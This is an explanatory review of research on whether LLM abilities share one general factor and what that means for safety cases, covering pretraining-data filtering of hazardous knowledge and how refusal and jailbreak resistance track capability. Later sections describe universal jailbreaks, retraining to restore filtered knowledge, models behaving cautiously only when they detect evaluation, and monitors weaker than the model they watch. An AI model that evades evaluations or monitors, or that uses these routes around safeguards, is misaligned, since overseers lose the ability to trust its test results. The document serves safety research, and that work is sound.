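More recent sets of benchmark scores also have one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis retained a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

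Epoch AI looked at rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks that shared at least five models. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. If mathematics and coding were largely unrelated abilities, we would expect a much wider gap.

The evidence for a second dimension is weaker in some of these collections. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component of the data behind the index explains about half the variance, the second is only borderline when compared with random data, and the rest looked like noise. The second component gives positive weight to agentic benchmarks, which test long tasks such as operating a computer, and negative weight to some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude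 models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Because Anthropic was known for concentrating on agentic coding, this pattern makes the component more believable than its size alone would suggest.

Krumdick and colleagues had unusually complete data, with 65 models answering every question in 163 tasks. One factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but up to three components were larger than random data would produce. Using a model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions, a multidimensional statistical model could predict its unseen scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points, which was better than a one-dimensional model could do. This is good evidence that the smaller dimensions are partly real, since noise wouldn't improve predictions on new tasks. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so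 it may not describe the strongest current systems as well.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found the most dimensions. They extracted eight factors from the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, including general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialist question-answering, graduate-level reasoning, instruction-following, and social and ethical judgement. Tasks that looked alike sometimes depended on different factors. For example, GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tests, but GPQA mostly needs scientific reasoning, while TriviaQA mostly needs finding evidence in text.

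The eight factors barely changed when Maimon and colleagues removed any single task, and all eight reappeared when 30% of the models were removed at random. But the highest loading on social and ethical judgement was only 0.38, so it is hard to infer much about a model from its score on that factor. The method also assumes that the skills are uncorrelated, which tends to spread a general ability across several factors instead of showing it as one.

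In 2026, a separate group extended the Epoch Capabilities Index from one axis to four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than the single-axis one. However, scores existed for only about 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Repeated runs also gave different axes until the group added assumptions, for example that a new release probably improves on the previous one in its family. The group also included human test-takers, who usually find the puzzles easy and the science questions very hard. Some of the need for extra axes therefore comes from differences between people and models, which are weak evidence about whether models differ from each other.

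In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify possible structures in advance and check which fits best. They compared six structures, ranging from one general factor to six unrelated ones, using data from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. They preferred a structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. On answers left out of the fit, this structure had an AUROC (a measure of how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the general factor alone. Six unrelated factors also reached 0.95, but they explained the correlations between benchmarks less well.

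Model size strongly predicted the general factor in this data but had no significant effect on the factor specific to instruction-following, which depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned the model. This is the clearest sign in these studies that one of the four abilities relevant to safety arguments can vary separately. A model's actual score on the instruction-following test still reflects general ability too, because the specific factor is only what is left after taking the general one out.

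### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers decide when to stop adding dimensions. Maimon and colleagues used two rules of thumb, that each factor should have a variance above 1 and that the factors together should account for 85% of the total variance. In the invented table, the first rule keeps one component and the second keeps two. Parallel analysis is usually a better guide, but Ilić and Gignac note that it gives the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases.

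The choice of tests probably matters more. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and none of the 12 tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this narrow range may have inflated the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave at most ten models a visual puzzle test that psychologists use to measure abstract reasoning in people. The scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks, though with so few models the true correlation could be much higher. Still, the finding shows how a set of mostly text-based tests could miss an ability altogether.

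Combining old and new models raises the correlations between benchmarks. Suppose we add two much older models to the invented table, each scoring 5% in both biology and coding. The correlation between biology and coding rises from 0.56 to 0.86. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes this effect in real data, where late models are better than early ones at everything. In 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

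Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. METR's time horizons benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

Whether this is a distortion depends on the question. Scores across several generations are the right evidence for whether a developer's next generation will be better at both biology and coding. But they understate the chance that a current model is ahead of its rivals in one and behind in the other. The common-cause claim is mostly about generations, so the pooled correlations give it some support. They show that abilities have risen together so far, but not whether they had to.

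Model size has a similar effect to release date. Kearns (2026) studied 19 groups of reasoning tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The average rank correlation between the groups was 0.64, and fell to 0.48 after adjusting for size. Tests therefore agree partly because larger models tend to score higher on all of them, but this explains far from all of the agreement. Parallel analysis suggested five factors before the adjustment and six after it.

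Tests that are too easy or too hard cause a different problem. When most models score above 90%, or nearly every model fails, there is little variation to correlate with scores on other tests. Scores also follow an S-curve as ability increases, rising slowly near the ends and quickly in the middle, whereas ordinary factor analysis assumes a straight line.

Kearns's results suggest that the choice of method can change the answer a lot. With the standard method, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. After a transformation that straightens the S-curve and an adjustment for model size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns attributes the original dominant factor mainly to model size. But the transformation alone gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so most of the change seems to come from how the method treats very low and very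 high scores.

Missing scores and near-duplicate models add further uncertainty. Epoch AI estimated the missing scores in its component analysis from the five most similar entries, which may make them look more typical than the real scores would have been. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are slightly altered versions of the same few base models, so 4,000 entries contain much less information than 4,000 independently trained models would.

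### How a small remainder can matter for safety

A dominant general factor can still leave large errors in predicting a particular ability. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor left 34% of the variance unexplained. The average test had a standard deviation of 20 points, so the typical gap between a model's score and the score predicted from its general ability was roughly 12 points (20 × √0.34). Little of that gap was random scoring error, because the tests were very reliable. Some may have come from other distortions, such as test questions leaking into the training data, but some reflected real differences in ability, because the factor for knowledge and reading accounted for part of it.

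A difference of twelve points could easily determine whether a model is above or below a threshold for dangerous capability. A developer that relied on a general index to judge biological knowledge would therefore sometimes conclude that a model was safe when a direct test would show otherwise, and sometimes add safeguards that the model didn't need.

The percentage of variance also doesn't measure how important an ability is, because it depends on how many tests measure that ability. Suppose 39 of 40 tests agree perfectly, and the other measures whether a model can tell a test from real use. If that ability is unrelated to the others, the first component will hold 39/40 of the variance, or 97.5%. The unrelated ability could determine whether a developer can trust its evaluations, even though most people would read 97.5% as overwhelming evidence for a single capability.

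This limitation is serious because the existing collections cover the four abilities very unevenly. They come closest to measuring hazardous knowledge, since several include questions on biology, chemistry or computer security, though most of these are harmless. One of the six benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues used tests instruction-following, which is also one of Maimon and colleagues' eight skills. The collections test strategic reasoning only indirectly, through agentic tasks that need planning but mostly don't involve an opponent. None of the factors in these studies represents situational awareness.

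Refusal is hard to fit into this picture because it depends on what a model is willing to do as well as on what it can do. A model that answers every dangerous question and one that refuses them all could have identical knowledge and so get the same score on an ordinary biology test. Benchmarks that include refusal also look less one-dimensional. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), one factor explained only 47% of the variance across 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) rejected a single-factor model even within one refusal benchmark.

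Epoch AI suggests testing how general the general dimension is by checking whether scores on a benchmark of something unusual, which developers have not trained for, correlate with scores on the other benchmarks. A test of evaluation awareness would be a good choice if researchers ran it on the same models as the standard benchmarks. They would need to compare models released at around the same time, since a high correlation across six years of models would be almost guaranteed.

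## Do scores rise together because of one shared ability or because developers train for everything?

A general factor describes a pattern in scores but doesn't explain its cause. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark results would look roughly the same.

In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and raising each one takes separate work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all the work at once.

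AI training has produced both narrow and broad abilities. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of fairly ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Epoch AI treats the Claude models' relative strength at agentic work and relative weakness at advanced mathematics as slight evidence that scores rise together because developers train for everything. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, which would be odd if one shared ability drove all the scores. But this spending doesn't settle the question, because training on one industry's tasks might still improve a model at others.

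### Spearman and Thomson

Psychologists had a similar dispute a century ago. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed that a single general ability was behind this. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without one. If the mind has many small, independent abilities and every test draws on a large share of them, any two tests will draw on some of the same abilities, and their scores will correlate.

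Suppose models have 100 small abilities that vary independently and by the same amount, and each benchmark score is the sum of 73 of them, picked at random. Two benchmarks then share about 53 abilities (73 × 0.73), so their correlation is about 53/73, or 0.73, which matches the average that Ilić and Gignac found among their 12 tests. With 12 such benchmarks, the first principal component would account for (1 + 11 × 0.73)/12, or 75%, of the variance. Yet only about two of the 100 abilities would contribute to all 12 benchmarks (100 × 0.73¹² ≈ 2.3).

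More careful factor analysis wouldn't do much to tell the two explanations apart. If one benchmark uses a share *p* of the abilities and another uses a share *q*, their expected correlation is √*p* × √*q*. A single general factor would also produce a correlation that is the product of two loadings.

Thomson's account also differs from the contingent world. If benchmarks draw on overlapping abilities, training a model to code will improve its biology somewhat, whether or not the developer wants that. To lower the biology score without affecting coding, the developer would have to remove the 20 or so abilities that biology uses and coding doesn't. Each of those abilities also contributes to most of the other ten benchmarks, so those scores would fall too. A developer can remove a dangerous capability without weakening others only if much of it depends on abilities that few other tasks use.

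### What the two worlds mean for a safety case

If scores rise together because of one shared ability, a developer can't make a model more useful without making it more capable of every kind of harm. A model that gets better at software also gets better at virology, at recognising tests and at planning around its overseers. Every inability argument will eventually fail if progress continues, and the developer can't choose to preserve any of them. The safeguard and propensity arguments would also weaken, but only where they rely on the model being unable to evade controls or fool tests.

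If abilities rise together only because developers train for all of them, a developer could leave dangerous virology out of training and keep its inability argument for pathogens while the model's coding improves. Leaving out strategic reasoning may be much harder, because many customers will pay for a model that can plan a week of work, while few need to know how to make a virus more transmissible. Commercial pressure could therefore keep strategic reasoning improving even if nothing technical links it to the other abilities.

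Experiments that change one ability on purpose can help show which world is closer to the truth.

### Removing hazardous knowledge from the training data

Pretraining-data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before a model's main training. Researchers can then compare the resulting model with one trained on all the documents.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this exam, so they made one version without the questions that other models could guess from the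 options alone, and a second in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version, and they saw no apparent net loss of ability outside biology.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect from work at Anthropic. The researchers removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a model described only as medium-sized. Its accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's 8.7-point advantage over guessing. Scores on harmless chemistry and biology, code and prose did not drop significantly. Since the unfiltered model did only slightly better than guessing, this experiment is weak evidence about models that know the subject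 well.

Two studies from 2026 separated subjects more sharply. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities, which their models were too small to have. They removed individual tokens (words or pieces of words) from the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was then only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, with a slight loss in biology and no visible loss in other subjects.

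In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model small removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. During training, text on one of these subjects always updated that subject's module but updated the shared part of the model only some of the time. Deleting a module afterwards removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data would have, and the model's general performance held up. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that one training run therefore gives a developer 16 combinations of subjects to choose from. This result is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the deep world.

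So far, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models has widened with size, both in Rathi and Radford's experiments and in those of Roland and colleagues, who tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. These models are small, and perhaps one shared ability would let a larger one work out the missing subject from everything else it knows, but then filtering should matter less as models grow. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which help with any subject, while larger models learn more that is specific to each one.

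Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured how much of the improvement from increasing model size was general. They trained models on protein sequences instead of text, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger unfiltered models were better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models showed 99% of this improvement for non-viral proteins but only 36% for viral ones. The viral figure is uncertain (95% interval 13% to 60%), but it suggests that part of the models' skill with viral proteins came from general ability and the rest required viral data.

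Hazardous knowledge therefore looks at least partly separate from general ability, but the other abilities that matter to a safety case may not be. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts, which are found in a small share of documents, and fails on propensities such as toxicity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Strategic reasoning is probably even harder to filter out, since a model could learn it from novels, business plans, military history or code. Chen and colleagues propose filtering out AI research that describes strategies for scheming and deception, which might make models less able and less inclined to scheme, but they didn't test this.

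### How a filtered model can regain the knowledge

The simplest way to give a model information that was filtered out of its training data is to put it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and asked them with and without the paper's abstract, which contained the answer. Their filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A model with a search tool might therefore be able to help an attacker even if it never learned the subject. They reply that such a model adds little, because the attacker could have run the same search. That seems right for a single fact, but less so for a model that can combine 50 papers into a working plan. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents may also help users restore capabilities that developers filtered out. Strong general ability could then make up for missing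 knowledge, even if the two are separate inside the model.

An attacker who has the model's weights can also train it on the missing material. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the compute for such an attack costs less than $100, and restoring their own largest protein model cost at most about $80. These figures exclude the cost of finding suitable data, which may be the bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests, which are fairly harmless, cost over $200,000 to make.

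This limit is most serious for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A company that keeps its weights private can block most retraining, though it may well want to give its model a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second defence, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, helped when the answer was in the prompt. None of their defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information.

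Filters also miss some of the text they are meant to remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a small model from learning Spanish by filtering its training data, a mix of Spanish and English stories. Filtering became much less effective once even a few Spanish stories slipped through. A stricter filter removes more harmless text. According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

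A large average drop in knowledge may leave a particular danger in place. In Maiwald and colleagues' largest model, retroviruses accounted for over three quarters of the lost performance at predicting viral sequences. The model was almost as good as before at predicting mutations in the family that includes influenza. An inability argument about pandemic flu would need a test on flu, because an average over all viruses would make the model look less capable on flu than it is.

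Filtering can affect the safeguard argument too. After Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model trained on filtered documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports that models refuse more precisely the more they retain of the hazardous subject. These findings may be compatible, because Rathi and Radford's filtered models could tell medical text from other text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A model trained without virology could perhaps learn to refuse the whole subject and still be bad at identifying the dangerous questions within it. Filtering might then strengthen a developer's inability argument but weaken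 its safeguards, or at least make the model less useful to honest biologists.

It is unclear how much of this holds for frontier models. The largest language model in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, was not trained as a chatbot or agent, and answered mostly multiple-choice questions. Anthropic has not used removable modules in any Claude model, and warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of an open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that AI companies reveal very little about such work, so outsiders can't easily tell how well it worked.

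### Which abilities rise when developers improve one

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when developers raise one ability, rather than hold it down through filtering. They used scores from more than 1,500 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. A strong base model raises all the scores of the models fine-tuned from it, which makes abilities look more closely linked than they are. To account for this, they compared models that share a base. They treated fine-tuning as an intervention that changes some abilities directly and others only as a consequence.

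In their best-fitting account, general problem-solving affects instruction-following, which in turn affects advanced mathematics. If this is right, improving an earlier ability tends to raise the later ones, but a developer could improve advanced mathematics without changing general problem-solving. This account doesn't fit neatly into either of Epoch AI's worlds.

The order depends on several assumptions:

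- Every benchmark score is a weighted sum of the same few abilities, with the same weights for every base model.
- Abilities affect each other linearly and in one direction only, so mathematics can't feed back into general problem-solving.
- The order is the same for every base model, although the strength of each link can differ.
- Apart from these links, whatever fine-tuning does to one ability is roughly independent of what it does to the others.

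The first assumption did not hold for all the data. Three of the eight most common base models had clearly different patterns of scores, and Jin and colleagues left them out. The last assumption is also doubtful, because it partly rules out the contingent world in advance. If developers who add instruction-following data usually add mathematics data as well, the two abilities will rise together without either causing the other. The method tolerates some dependence of this kind, but a strong habit of adding both could look like a causal link.

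Jin and colleagues tested one link directly by fine-tuning three models on about 500 examples of instruction-following. The models' scores on hard mathematics problems went up. They suggest that some of the mathematics gains seen after fine-tuning come from following the test's instructions better, not from better mathematics. Instruction training might similarly raise a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge without teaching it any biology.

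The link from general problem-solving to instruction-following is much less secure. When Jin and colleagues added two more base models, the first factor changed into a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction-following, while the link from instruction-following to mathematics remained. Jin's and Hardy's teams, using the same leaderboard, both found that instruction-following depends less on scale than general problem-solving does. Developers therefore can't count on scale alone to make a model follow restrictions better.

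## Do refusal and instruction-following rise with general ability?

Models tend to follow ordinary instructions better as their general ability rises, but how reliably they refuse harmful requests seems to depend much more on the developer's work than on the model's general ability. The evidence mostly doesn't support the idea that more capable models automatically become worse at refusing, which would weaken the safeguard and inability arguments together, as the common-cause claim predicts. Nor does it generally show that refusal automatically improves with capability, in which case the safeguard argument would grow stronger as the inability argument weakened.

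### Which safety scores track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early check in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as common sense, medicine and mathematics. The first principal component of these scores explained about 71% of the variance, and they used each model's score on it as its capabilities score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and the scores on each of a range of safety benchmarks, with every benchmark oriented so that a higher score meant a safer model.

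Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. A developer could improve its scores on these just by training a bigger model, then present the result as progress on safety, which the paper's title calls "safetywashing". Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

Tests of how well a model does what people ask were in the half that tracked capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups that another model grades, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated negatively with capability on three collections of jailbreaks (−0.28, −0.31 and −0.43), so the more capable models were jailbroken slightly more often. With 26 models, though, chance is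 an unlikely explanation only for correlations beyond about ±0.39, and only one of these three is that strong. The results are decent evidence that more capable models weren't more resistant to jailbreaks, but weak evidence that they were less resistant.

More capable chat models were also more sycophantic, meaning they more often repeated the answer a user seemed to prefer (a correlation of −0.67). Refusals fail when a model puts the user's wishes above the developer's restrictions, and sycophancy may be a mild form of the same tendency, although agreeing with someone's opinion is very different from helping with a pathogen.

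### Two dimensions without labels

*BenchMIRT* (2026), a larger and more recent comparison by the non-profit research institute Ai2, analysed the results of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten test safety, but the analysis, based on multidimensional item response theory, did not use those labels. It found two dominant dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety, and the same two appeared every time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

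The table shows how scores on ten of the benchmarks correlated with the two dimensions.

| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety axis, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 0.72 | −0.34 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| WildGuardTest | Response to harmful requests | 0.40 | −0.87 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
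| WildJailbreak | Resisting jailbreaks, plus some harmless requests | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| StrongReject | Refusing harmful requests | −0.16 | −0.84 |
| XSTest | An even mix of harmful and harmless requests | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The negative signs in the last column probably mean that the safety axis runs from safe to unsafe, not that models with more of the safety ability do worse on safety tests. An item response model predicts each answer from the product of a model's ability and the question's weight on that ability, so reversing the sign of both leaves every prediction unchanged. The direction is therefore arbitrary, and Ai2 does not explain the one it published. Ai2's descriptions also suggest that higher scores on the safety benchmarks mean less harm, since it calls ToxiGen fairly saturated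 because models average 92% on it, and models earn credit on WMDP for lacking dangerous knowledge. If we reverse the axis, the refusal benchmarks correlate with safety at 0.84 to 0.91, and IFEval at 0.34.

The general-reasoning column doesn't have this problem. Squaring each correlation gives the share of variation that a benchmark has in common with general reasoning, which is about half for IFEval, a tenth for HarmBench and a fiftieth for WildJailbreak. IFEval tracks general reasoning about as closely as the mathematics benchmark does. Instruction-following therefore largely comes with general ability, but refusal mostly doesn't.

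About half of the variation in IFEval scores remains, however, which leaves room for the separate instruction-following factor that Hardy and colleagues found.

IFEval tests a fairly easy kind of instruction-following, which limits its support for the safeguard argument. It checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a length limit, when no attacker is asking the model to ignore them.

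The most worrying result is on WMDP, a set of questions on dangerous biology, chemistry and computer security. Ai2 counts refusing or failing to provide the dangerous knowledge as success, so a correlation of −0.89 means that models with better general reasoning knew much more of it. Ren and colleagues also reversed the scores and found correlations between −0.81 and −0.88. On HarmBench, Ai2's models with better reasoning refused only slightly more. A developer that made its models more capable without working on safeguards would therefore probably lose its inability argument and get little help from refusals.

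The number of dimensions is weaker evidence than the correlations, because ten of the 16 benchmarks were safety tests and Ai2 notes that other benchmarks could produce different dimensions. Still, the two-dimensional model predicted well. It was right 79% of the time about whether an AI model would answer an unseen question correctly, compared with 70% for predictions based on the AI model's overall score on that benchmark.

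All 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier, and none is a closed model from a leading company. Developers of open-weight models probably vary widely in how much safety training they do, which could hide a modest effect of general ability. But pooling models of very different sizes usually raises correlations, so the low correlations for refusal are more convincing.

### Why refusing and answering pull against each other

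A good refusal score can come from better judgement or from refusing more of everything. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* helps to separate these. The researchers tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Among the models with complete results, one factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. These names summarise which benchmarks went together, and the researchers consider "at least two" factors the robust conclusion.

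HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests, ranked models similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests therefore tended to refuse more of these harmless ones too.

A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a model gives every request a danger score and refuses anything above a cut-off. Scores for harmful requests average 2, scores for harmless requests that look harmful average 1, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The first three rows below differ only in the cut-off. In the last row, the model is better at telling the two kinds of request apart, so scores for harmful requests average 3 instead of 2.

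| Model | Cut-off | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1.5 | 69% | 69% |
| Strict | 1.0 | 84% | 50% |
| Very strict | 0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| Better judgement | 2.0 | 84% | 84% |

Scores for refusing and answering correlate negatively across models that differ only in strictness, but positively across models that differ mainly in judgement, because better judgement improves both scores. The strong negative correlations in the real data suggest that these models differed more in strictness than in judgement.

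General ability presumably helps with judgement, since a model has to understand a request to see that it is harmless. Ai2's results fit this. The harmless prompts in WildJailbreak depended more on general reasoning, the harmful ones depended more on safety, and XSTest, which contains both kinds of prompt, was split between the two dimensions. A developer, by contrast, can set strictness at almost any level of capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* can't test these claims directly, because none of its eight benchmarks measures general capability.

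A developer could therefore strengthen its refusals without waiting for a smarter model, but it would also refuse more legitimate requests. In the invented example, moving from lenient to very strict stops most of the harmful requests that were getting through, but also turns away more than half of the honest biologists who used to get an answer. Commercial pressure discourages such strictness. A model with better judgement would turn away fewer legitimate users, so general ability may help the safeguard argument indirectly by making strict refusals more practical.

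Refusing harmful requests also involves more than one trait. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* examined how 81 models responded to 398 HarmBench prompts. The best single-factor statistical model was clearly worse at predicting unseen responses than one with separate factors for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. Ai2 likewise found that the copyright prompts were much less closely related to safety than the other prompts.

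This limits how much an overall score can support a safety case about pathogens. A quarter of those 398 prompts concern copyright, and about a seventh concern chemical or biological harm. A developer could raise its model's HarmBench score by making it refuse more requests for song lyrics, without improving the safeguards against someone planning a biological attack.

### Fixed prompts and determined attackers

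Most of these benchmarks use fixed prompts, whereas a determined attacker keeps changing the request until the model complies. A model's refusal score may therefore be a poor measure of how well it would resist such attackers, who matter most in a safety case.

There is good evidence for this objection. Among the models in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, average pass rates on three other refusal benchmarks were between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every prompt. Yet the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of harmful requests, for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The forbidden information it obtained with these jailbreaks was also about as accurate as what a similar model with no safeguards would have provided.

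Even a jailbreak test can be misleading if it counts only single attempts. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement. But an attacker with ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would succeed at least once 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent. A model that refuses a request once will often refuse a similar one, which lowers the figure, while attackers learn from their failures, which raises it. The company may also notice and ban the account before the tenth attempt.

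A model might also refuse more strictly because it recognises the test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes an experiment in which a prompt told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When models became cautious only on some questions, their answers formed an odd pattern, such as failing easy questions and passing hard ones. A statistical check caught 90% to 97% of these cases but also wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. It caught only 35% of cases where models were cautious throughout, because they looked like ordinary strict models. Adding a comparison with each model's earlier results raised detection to between 94% and 97% in every condition. These models were following a prompt, and a model that had learned to evade such checks would probably be harder to catch.

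Fixed tests still have some value. If a well-known prompt gets past a model's safeguards, an expert will too, so a bad score is informative even when a good one isn't. Fixed tests are also easy enough to run on hundreds of models, so they are useful for studying correlations. To measure how strong a particular safeguard is, a developer needs people who are trying to break it.

### Investment against capability

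The UK institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The testers broke the earlier system with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new attack for the later one. They expect a novice would take far longer.

Newer models are usually both more capable and better defended, so this comparison can't separate the two causes. Differences within a single model can, because its general ability stays the same. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The difference came from the company's effort, which had gone into a narrow set of biological requests.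 Among recent models from different companies, the time also ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

The institute also compared models' scores on the science benchmark GPQA with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), a correlation of about 0.31. Ai2's figure for HarmBench was 0.32. The closeness is partly luck, because the tests and models were different, but both figures suggest a weak positive link. The objection to fixed tests still partly applies to the competition data, because the figure comes from a curated set of attacks.

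Davies recalled that some people had expected smarter models to understand situations well enough that nobody could get harmful help from them. He had not yet seen evidence that this was the main reason for improvement. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that companies put into developing, testing and deploying them, including separate classifiers that flag harmful exchanges. Without such protection, the gains largely disappear. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

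Greater capability can make a system easier to attack if the defences don't keep up. The institute gives the example of a monitor that is weaker than the model it watches and can't interpret everything the model can. Rising capability can defeat the safeguard argument in this way, but the developer can respond by improving the monitor.

The 2026 evidence also points towards investment, although it is less detailed. OpenAI credits new training techniques for Astra's greater resistance, but Astra is also more capable than its predecessor, so the improvement alone doesn't prove this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a clearer case, because the two are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Two products with the same underlying ability can therefore differ a lot in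 how much they help an attacker.

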